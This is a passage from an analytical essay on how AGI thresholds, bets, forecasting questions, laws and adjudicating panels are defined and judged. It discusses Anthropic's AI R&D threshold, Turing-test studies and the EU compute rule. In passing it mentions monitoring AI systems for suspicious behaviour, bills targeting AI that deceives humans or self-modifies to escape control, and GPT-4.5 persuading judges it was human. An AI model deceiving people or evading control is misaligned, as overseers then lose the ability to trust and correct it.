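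METR then examined the company's confidential data. Its main finding, reported by AP (2026) on 5 November, was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

With a range of 1.3 to 3, the true figure could be above or below 2. A doubling can't be ruled out, but Anthropic's policy requires the company to determine that the threshold has been met. The policy sets a lower standard for the cause, since it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Further acceleration must seem "likely". Two people could therefore agree on the evidence for each part and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

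Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that they had already done so by 15 July, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

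Whether progress meets the threshold can depend on which year sets the baseline. Suppose an index rose by 10 points in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly, and the threshold is double that. If AI contributed little in 2025, the baseline is 15 and the threshold is 30, which the 2026 rise doesn't reach. If AI was already important that year, the baseline is 10 and the threshold is 20, which the 2026 rise exceeds. A finding that AI mattered earlier therefore makes the threshold easier to meet. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it also thought its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued.

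A policy could avoid much of this argument by naming the index and the baseline years. Anthropic requires the baseline to cover at least three generations of models, but doesn't specify the index or the years.

Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Shortly before, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. It based the new statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with the assessment that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company can meet the criterion for speed by forecasting a doubling, even if no single model meets the threshold.

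It makes sense for a safety measure to use forecasts, because benchmark results describe research the company has already finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how fast it expected progress to be, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. A company can reasonably keep its research methods secret, but it could still publish the size and date of the acceleration it forecasts, so that people could later compare the forecast with what happened.

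### What happens once a company crosses the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic promised to stop if it had to, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot follow alone.

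Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence the rest. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to plan for. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

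This argument works only if the careful company reduces the danger from others by more than it adds itself. Any company can make the same argument, and if all of them believe they are the most careful, none will stop. A promise to pause is also most valuable when it is hard to keep, so removing it for that reason defeats much of its purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, shares the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep. GovAI is right about that, but Anthropic could have been honest and still promised to pause for a fixed period, such as 60 days, which would have been much easier to keep than a promise of an open-ended halt.

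At the research threshold, Anthropic now plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the outsiders in its reward programme do;
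- publish its progress in risk reports, with outside review.

Anthropic had met a version of the fourth goal before it declared the threshold reached. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters for biological weapons.

None of these measures requires the company to stop, but it promises to delay development or release in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have a comparable model can make that argument themselves, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic had this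 situation in mind when it rewrote the policy, and it is probably the one in which people outside the companies would most want somebody to slow down.

Anthropic did slow down in one respect. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause did not cover development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", though it supports laws that limit the speed at which AI can improve itself. It describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in situations its commitments do not cover. Readers could not have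 predicted this pause from the policy, which also does not specify what would have to happen for it to end.

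## Writing a bet or a forecasting question

Anthropic was able to reword its research threshold on its own, even as its models approached it. People who have made a bet can't change its terms unless the other side agrees. Similarly, a forecasting question's author publishes the resolution criteria (the rules for settling the question) on a known date, and forecasters who are wrong lose points or play money. Bets and forecasting questions are therefore the strictest public commitments about AGI, but some of the best-known ones depend on tests that nobody is running.

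### The two Metaculus questions

People who quote a forecast for AGI often take it from one of two Metaculus questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), asks when a single system will meet four conditions.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest has not run since 2019 |
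| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Very probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score within easy reach; training limit hard to check |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Probably within reach, but unconfirmed |

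In a Turing test, judges chat by text with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind for chatbots. Winograd schemas are sentences that require common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. Their inventors hoped that statistics from large bodies of text would not be enough to solve them, but Cohn writes in a chapter for the OECD that this approach did far better than expected.

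The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT question or report its progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This excludes a bundle of separate programs, but not a single language model that a developer has trained on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the game, and that can do little else.

The Turing test is the condition that delays resolution. A company could settle the game condition in less than a week, since 100 hours is just over four days, but a Turing test needs an organiser, judges, human participants and a system that will falsely claim to be human. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) also calls it the hardest condition, because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with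 the result "Ambiguous".

Some people think a system has already met this condition. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three achievements towards weak AGI in March 2026, including an equivalent of the Loebner test. But GPT-4.5, one of the models Mollick cited, got its main Turing-test result in five-minute conversations with ordinary volunteers, which is a weak substitute for a test by judges who know how to unmask a chatbot.

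In December 2024 the median date in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. In October 2025 it was 17 October 2027, and in June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. The date stayed two years away for eighteen months, even though AI systems improved a great deal in that time. Forecasters may have been too optimistic, or they may have been waiting for somebody to organise a test.

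### Why the harder question depends on a model car

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) leaves out the word "weakly". Its full criteria appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market that uses play money. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio files, with judges who ask difficult questions designed to expose it;
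- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, using suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

Leading models can probably meet the question-answering and programming conditions, but developers now use harder tests and seldom report the exact figures needed. A bad answer key in one subject could also make the rule about every subject impossible to meet.

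Forecasters seem to expect the model car to take longest. In October 2025 the estimate in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, while the estimate for the harder AGI question was June 2033. Since the written tests are easy, most of the four-year gap presumably comes from the robotics task, although different people answered the two questions. By June 2026 the estimate for the harder question was February 2033, with a middle range from March 2029 to June 2041. DeepMind's levels of AGI require no physical tasks, so the 2033 estimate is not a forecast of AGI in that sense.

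The developers can settle the question without a full demonstration by making a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts of his choice can also settle it by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark that OpenAI had reached AGI doesn't qualify, because he didn't say that Astra could do these four things.

A common complaint about both questions is that people forecast the headline instead of the conditions, though nobody knows how many forecasters have read the conditions. The easier question's headline originally said "artificial general intelligence", but Metaculus later changed it to "weakly general AI", which describes the conditions better. The harder question may have the same problem. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* give a 76% chance that the market's creator won't want to call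 the system that meets the conditions AGI, though only a handful of people have traded on it.

### Kurzweil, Kapor and the Turing test

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor tried much harder to specify a Turing test. *Bet 1* (2002) records their $20,000 wager. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test by the end of 2029, and Kapor wins otherwise. The money goes to a charity linked to the winner.

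Alan Turing's 1950 paper left many details open. People often quote his figures of five minutes and a 70% chance of a correct identification, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these belonged to a prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not part of the test. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fill the gaps as follows:

1. Each man appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know.
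2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours at a time. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews.
3. Each judge says whether each candidate is human, and ranks all four from least to most human.
4. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

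The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. Suppose the computer is so convincing that the judges rank the four candidates at random. It would then have a 36 in 64 chance, or about 56%, of passing the ranking test in each trial. If one success in three trials is enough, it passes the ranking part of a session about 92% of the time (1 − 0.44³). If it has to succeed in all three, it passes about 18% of the time (0.56³). The committee can write more detailed rules, and it should set the required number of passes before anyone has seen a trial.

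### What recent Turing tests found

Language models now do very well in short Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then choose the human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026). The researchers later ran 15-minute games, in which judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time.

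In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted in advance that Finnish judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine, because models see much less Finnish than English in training. The prediction was wrong. After games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, 17 of the 36 judges identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

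That result is less conclusive than it looks because there were so few judges. The researchers counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and a small sample makes such a difference hard to detect. The 95% confidence interval includes an accuracy of nearly two-thirds. The judges also averaged only about five questions each, and had to answer another player's questions during the same game.

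More skilled judges would probably have done better. The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, because many took slang as a sign of a human. They did best when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, though the evidence for that is weaker. In the American five-minute tests, only 12% of judges tried questions about knowledge or reasoning. The committee for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet can choose judges who know what to ask.

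*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reports a test with no time limit, in which only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human. GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it suggests that a model that passes a five-minute test may fail a longer one.

None of these experiments would settle the bet. Even the 15-minute games gave judges only an eighth of the time the rules require with each candidate, and none of the experiments used the ranking. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled enough judges for its promoters to declare success, but Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing on the bet, partly because those conversations lasted only five minutes.

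Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win. In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question by Barnett (2020) gave him an 85% chance, while users of Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him 60% that July. The separate Metaculus forecast for a long, adversarial test implied a 50% to 75% chance that an AI would pass by the end of 2029. That test may be harder because it requires expert judges, but some forecasters may also have answered a simpler question than the one in the rules.

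A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* raised another possibility, that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. In that case Kapor would win even if everyone agreed the technology was good enough. That may seem unfair to Kurzweil, but the rules would at least settle the bet.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI would be able to do a list of tasks. Supporters raised the pool to $500,000, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), but Musk didn't reply. In December 2024 Marcus agreed to a bet on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

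| Task | The case that AI could do it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the plot twists and jokes | Plausible, though models still make many visual errors |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Good |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Plausible; reliability is the difficulty |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Good, after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though those games are small |
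| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausible; reliability is the difficulty |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Good on length, doubtful on "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Weak |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Weak |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very good |

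Marcus takes a much harsher view. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero". That figure is hard to defend for proofs, because AI agents have formalised much longer ones than the bet requires. But he can fairly say that nobody has run the agreed test, which requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. He is also a party to the bet, and a panel of judges chosen by both men will decide it.

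The word "reliably" and the bans on invented facts make several tasks harder than they sound. If a model invents 1% of its citations, independently, a brief that cites 30 cases has only a 74% chance of containing no invented citations (0.99³⁰). The discovery task is difficult because of the comparison it uses. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether such a result counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery made with little human help.

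One reader objected that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks go well beyond AGI, because hardly any person could do even one of them. The arithmetic of the bet supports this. Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, so AI must do at least one of these three even if it does all the others. If AI had a 90% chance of doing each of the other seven tasks and a 20% chance of doing each of these three, all independent, Brundage would win only about 27% of the time.

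Marcus and Brundage never claimed that an ordinary person could do every task. They took the list partly from criteria for matching leading humans, and reasonably agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But a win for Marcus would not be strong evidence against AGI, since a system could do everything a typical graduate can and still score only seven.

The odds also favour Marcus. He donates $2,000 if he loses, while Brundage donates $20,000 if he does. Brundage therefore needs at least about a 91% chance of winning (20/22) for the terms to be worthwhile. In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance at 17%. But both men have promised to donate the same amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides which charities get the money, and their reputations are probably the larger stake.

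### Narrower bets

A wager between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano was much easier to settle. They bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano thought the chance was below 8%, and Yudkowsky thought it was above 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the gold-medal forecast as the only one of five settled forecasts to come true.

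The Olympiad takes place every year regardless of interest in AI, with new problems and hundreds of contestants who provide a human comparison. Even so, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about what would count. One assumed that only the 2025 contest mattered, while another thought a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems late. Gemini's result made the argument irrelevant, but a model that had succeeded only on the old problems, whose solutions were already public, would have caused a real dispute.

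Making the bet this clear meant that its result would provide little evidence about AGI. Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of a gold medal was about twice Christiano's, so a gold medal should make an observer trust Yudkowsky's view of AI progress somewhat more. It doesn't show that the winning system could do anything outside mathematics.

Official statistics can settle a bet on a broader claim. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed by five people in August 2026, is on whether real US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Three of them, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even.

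They measure growth from the previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count as an explosion. If output fell by 20% and then rose by 25%, it would only be back where it started (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), but a bet on simple annual growth would count the 25% rise.

### Drafting the resolution criteria

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that forecasting platforms are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Question writers can prevent much of this by planning for ordinary failures, such as a contest closing or developers no longer reporting a benchmark.

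**Every outside test needs a fallback.** One forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* concerns software tasks that take people at least eight hours, and relies on METR's evaluation "and/or other publicly available evaluations", so the question can still be resolved if METR stops testing. But it's unclear from "and/or" which evaluation to use if two of them disagree. A ranked list would make this clear, for example: "We will use METR's estimate. If METR has published none in the previous six months, we will use the estimate from the UK AI Security Institute."

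**The terms should require one system for all the tasks.** Marcus and Brundage exclude "10 completely separate systems", which leaves room to argue about three or four. They also allow some tailoring to each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A stricter author can insist on a single system and forbid further training between tasks.

**The question should specify what happens if nobody runs the test.** Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system could pass and an independent 50% chance that anyone will test it. If an untested system counts as a failure, the correct forecast is 40%, which readers may take as doubt about the technology. If the question becomes void instead, the correct forecast is 80%. Marcus and Brundage instead let their judges credit AI with a task that nobody has tried, if they think it was feasible within the cost limit. AI is then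 not penalized for a lack of interest in testing it, but the judges have to rule on an experiment that never took place. If the stakes justify the expense, the parties can set aside money at the start to pay for the test.

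## Choosing who decides

Marcus and Brundage can leave hard cases to judges they both choose, because they are the only parties to their bet. A declaration of AGI may affect workers, customers and rival companies who never accepted the criterion. Whoever writes the criterion therefore has to choose a judge whom outsiders have some reason to trust.

### Seven possible judges

| Judge | Independence | Access to the model | Competence | Speed | Legitimacy |
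|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Low | Full, but through managers | Mixed | Days | Low outside the company |
| Panel chosen by the parties | Depends on who appoints it | Whatever the contract grants | High | Months | Accepted by the parties |
| Keeper of a test | Usually good | Mostly released models | High on its own test | Days or weeks | Good among researchers |
| Forecasting platform | High | None | Limited | Days, once evidence is public | Good among forecasters |
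| Government institute | High towards companies | By agreement | High | Weeks or months | Fairly high, but its findings bind nobody |
| Regulator | High towards companies | A legal right | Varies | Months | High |
| Court | High | By order, within a lawsuit | Relies on expert witnesses | Years | High |

These ratings are rough, and a particular board or regulator could be much better or worse. But the judges with the easiest access to a model tend to be the least independent, and the most legitimate ones tend to be slow.

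OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare AGI from 2019 to 2025 and never used it. A board can ask to see anything, but most of what it knows comes from the managers whose work it is judging. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, former OpenAI directors testified that Sam Altman had not been truthful with them. Altman, who was fired by the board in 2023 and returned within days, denied trying to deceive it.

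Whoever maintains a test knows its flaws best, but may depend on a developer for money. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which maintains the test, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch had sensibly held back some problems to check whether OpenAI's access gave it an advantage, but people would still have trusted the score more if they had known about the funding from the start.

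The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 never ruled on anything. The UK AI Security Institute supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, but only three months after the release, and it had no power to delay a release. An author can avoid some of these weaknesses by dividing the work, for example by having an institute run the tests and a panel decide what the results mean under the contract.

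### A lawsuit that never reached the question

In March 2024 Elon Musk asked a court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. If the court had agreed, Microsoft's licence would not have covered GPT-4, though Musk was not a party to that contract. He refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

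By the time of the trial, Musk's claims against OpenAI and its leaders were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports, and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The case ended after 26 months without a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

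A judge who did reach that question would have had trouble finding a definition to apply. In a filing in the same case, OpenAI (2025) described AGI in two ways within a few pages. The first description was AI "with the ability to outperform humans", with no mention of how many tasks. The second was systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can also outperform them at most economically valuable work. This second description combines two definitions that OpenAI had used separately elsewhere, so a system that met only one would not qualify.

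Courts often give an undefined term its ordinary meaning. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for import duty. The justices accepted that botanists call it a fruit, but ruled it a vegetable because people serve it with dinner and not as dessert. The term "AGI" has no comparable everyday use that could settle an argument among specialists.

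The great advantage of courts is that they can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract, with its definition of AGI, became public only because of Musk's case. Courts are therefore more useful for enforcing a clear criterion, or for punishing someone who hid evidence from a panel, than for working out what AGI means.

### How Metaculus settles a disputed question

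Only the administrators of Metaculus can resolve its public questions. They follow the written resolution criteria, even where the background text on the same page suggests something else. They can also resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't provide for them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

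Suppose a company announces that its system has passed a Turing test but releases no transcripts. The administrators might resolve a question about it as Ambiguous. If the company releases the transcripts but the judges were its own employees, and the question's criteria neither allow nor forbid this, the administrators might annul the question instead.

A forecaster who notices a gap in an open question can report it. The administrators may then add a clarification, and are most willing to do so if the question is new or the change hardly affects its meaning. Once a question has closed, they demand stronger evidence for any complaint that nobody raised earlier. This rule is useful for any adjudicator because it discourages people from waiting until they have lost to point out an ambiguity. The administrators can also correct a past resolution if it was wrong given the information available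 at the time. If a source named in the criteria has shut down, they try to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question's author has specified otherwise.

The system works best for questions that somebody can check quickly. Metaculus' *Question writing* sets a policy of rejecting questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Looking up a published score takes less time, while deciding whether an AI system is "unified" could take weeks. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can give the decision to a Resolution Council, a named person or group. The guidance also tells question authors not to keep the decision for themselves, but the harder of the two AGI questions, from 2020, gives its author a vote.

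On Manifold Markets, by contrast, the person who created a market normally decides how it resolves. Moderators can overrule a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they let a defensible one stand, "even if poorly". Traders on an ambiguous question therefore have to predict the creator's decision as well as the event. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* discusses this problem. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of meeting the criteria on one reading and a 10% chance on another. A trader who thinks the creator is equally likely to choose either reading should forecast 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). Readers could mistake that forecast for uncertainty about the technology, although the trader is fairly sure what the system can do.

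### What lawmakers have written

No law in force appears to define AGI. The closest is the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which set up a steering committee of senior defence officials. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the committee to prepare policies for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section's list of definitions doesn't include AGI.

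The omission seems to have been deliberate. A Senate bill from July 2025, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but Congress dropped AGI from the title. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, adds that an earlier version of the act defined AGI by its "potential to match or exceed human intelligence" in most kinds of mental work. The word "potential" would have caused trouble in a contract, because it could cover a system that might reach that level only after more training. A committee that writes plans can work without a definition, because nobody gains or loses a legal right when it uses the term.

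A ban needs much more precision. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also outlaw systems able to disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar call these systems superintelligence, a word that usually refers to something well beyond AGI. But a system can meet the first criterion by matching human performance, so the bill would also ban AGI under many of the definitions in use.

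The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), there are six, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

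These traits are easier to test for than superintelligence, and they appear earlier, which makes them more useful to someone who wants to prevent it. But some of them appeared long ago. GPT-4.5 arguably showed a capacity to deceive when it convinced most judges in a Turing test that it was human. Reason points out that the sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the ban would apply immediately. The ban carries criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations, so a jury might have to decide what counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

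The sponsors can answer that a law against a possible catastrophe should err on the side of acting early. That is a good reason for an early trigger, but a weaker reason to make the first consequence a crime. The bill already contains a milder measure, which would require companies to submit their plans to a new federal department before development and get its approval before public deployment. Lawmakers could apply that requirement to systems with a precursor trait and keep the ban for those that meet the full definition. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another bill, which would have the government assess systems that match or exceed human cognition in most domains, run on their own for long periods and might modify themselves to escape control. A loose definition would do less damage in that bill, because a system that met it would only face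 an assessment.

### Compute as a proxy

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem of defining general intelligence by starting with computing power. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, regulators presume that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

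The figure makes the first decision very easy. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so an official could determine within minutes that it exceeds the threshold. By contrast, Musk's question about the same model went unanswered for 26 months. Developers can also calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

Compute is much less accurate as a guide to ability. For a typical language model, the number of training operations is roughly

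6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would take it just over, though its users might not notice any difference.

Capable models can also fall well below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations with a ninth as many two years later, or about 5.6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not cover the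 new model.

The Act provides ways to correct errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the best evidence. For models below the threshold, an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model has equivalent capabilities or poses a concrete risk. The Commission can then investigate and apply the same duties to that model. The panel can start this process itself, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI's panel would have had to wait for OpenAI to declare AGI.

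A contract about AGI could use a similar presumption. Passing a named test would count as meeting the criterion unless the other party persuaded a panel otherwise within, say, 60 days. The test would settle the easy cases without the expense of a panel, which would hear only the cases that someone thought worth disputing.

### Designing a panel

Commercial arbitrators and drug-approval committees have dealt with most of the problems an AGI panel would face, and researchers have studied how well both perform.

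The parties first need a way to appoint the people who will decide. In arbitration, each side often appoints one member, and those two choose a chair. Van den Berg (2011) examined about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments. Party-appointed arbitrators dissented in 34 of them, and the losing side had appointed nearly every dissenter. That could happen without bad faith, because each side looks for someone whose known views suit its case. But in an experiment by Puig and Strezhnev (2017), arbitration professionals leaned towards whichever side they were told had appointed them.

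If each party appoints one member and both members always support their own side, the chair decides alone. If each neutral member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, compared with 80% for a chair alone. It is therefore better for an outside body to appoint every member from a list that both parties approved when they signed.

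The second step is to exclude people with conflicts of interest. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of experts who advised the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's product about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members whose only ties were to that company. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An AGI panel should therefore be most careful about people whose income depends on a single developer. Former employees may still own valuable shares. According to KTVU, one OpenAI employee testified at the Musk trial that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Members should also agree not to work for either party for a few years afterwards, since the hope of a job can influence a vote as much as a past salary.

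Members then need access to the model, including versions the developer hasn't released. Developers have strong reasons to refuse if nobody has settled this beforehand. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a second-hand report that the two companies drafted contracts before abandoning the idea for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A rival with access could use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy, and a tester's written warning could become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway. A panel with no ties to a rival reduces the risk of copying, especially if its members work on the developer's premises and the developer logs their queries. The legal risk is a reason to make access compulsory, because a company that fears a written warning may prefer not to ask for one. The panel should also be able to check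 that it has the same model the company uses internally, not a weaker version.

The fourth step is to set the standard of proof as a number and decide how to combine the members' views. Suppose the standard is 90%, and five members put the probability that a system meets the criterion at 95%, 92%, 88%, 85% and 60%. All five think it more likely than not, so a simple vote might be unanimous, but the median is 88%, which is below the standard. Asking for probabilities and taking the median keeps to the standard the parties chose.

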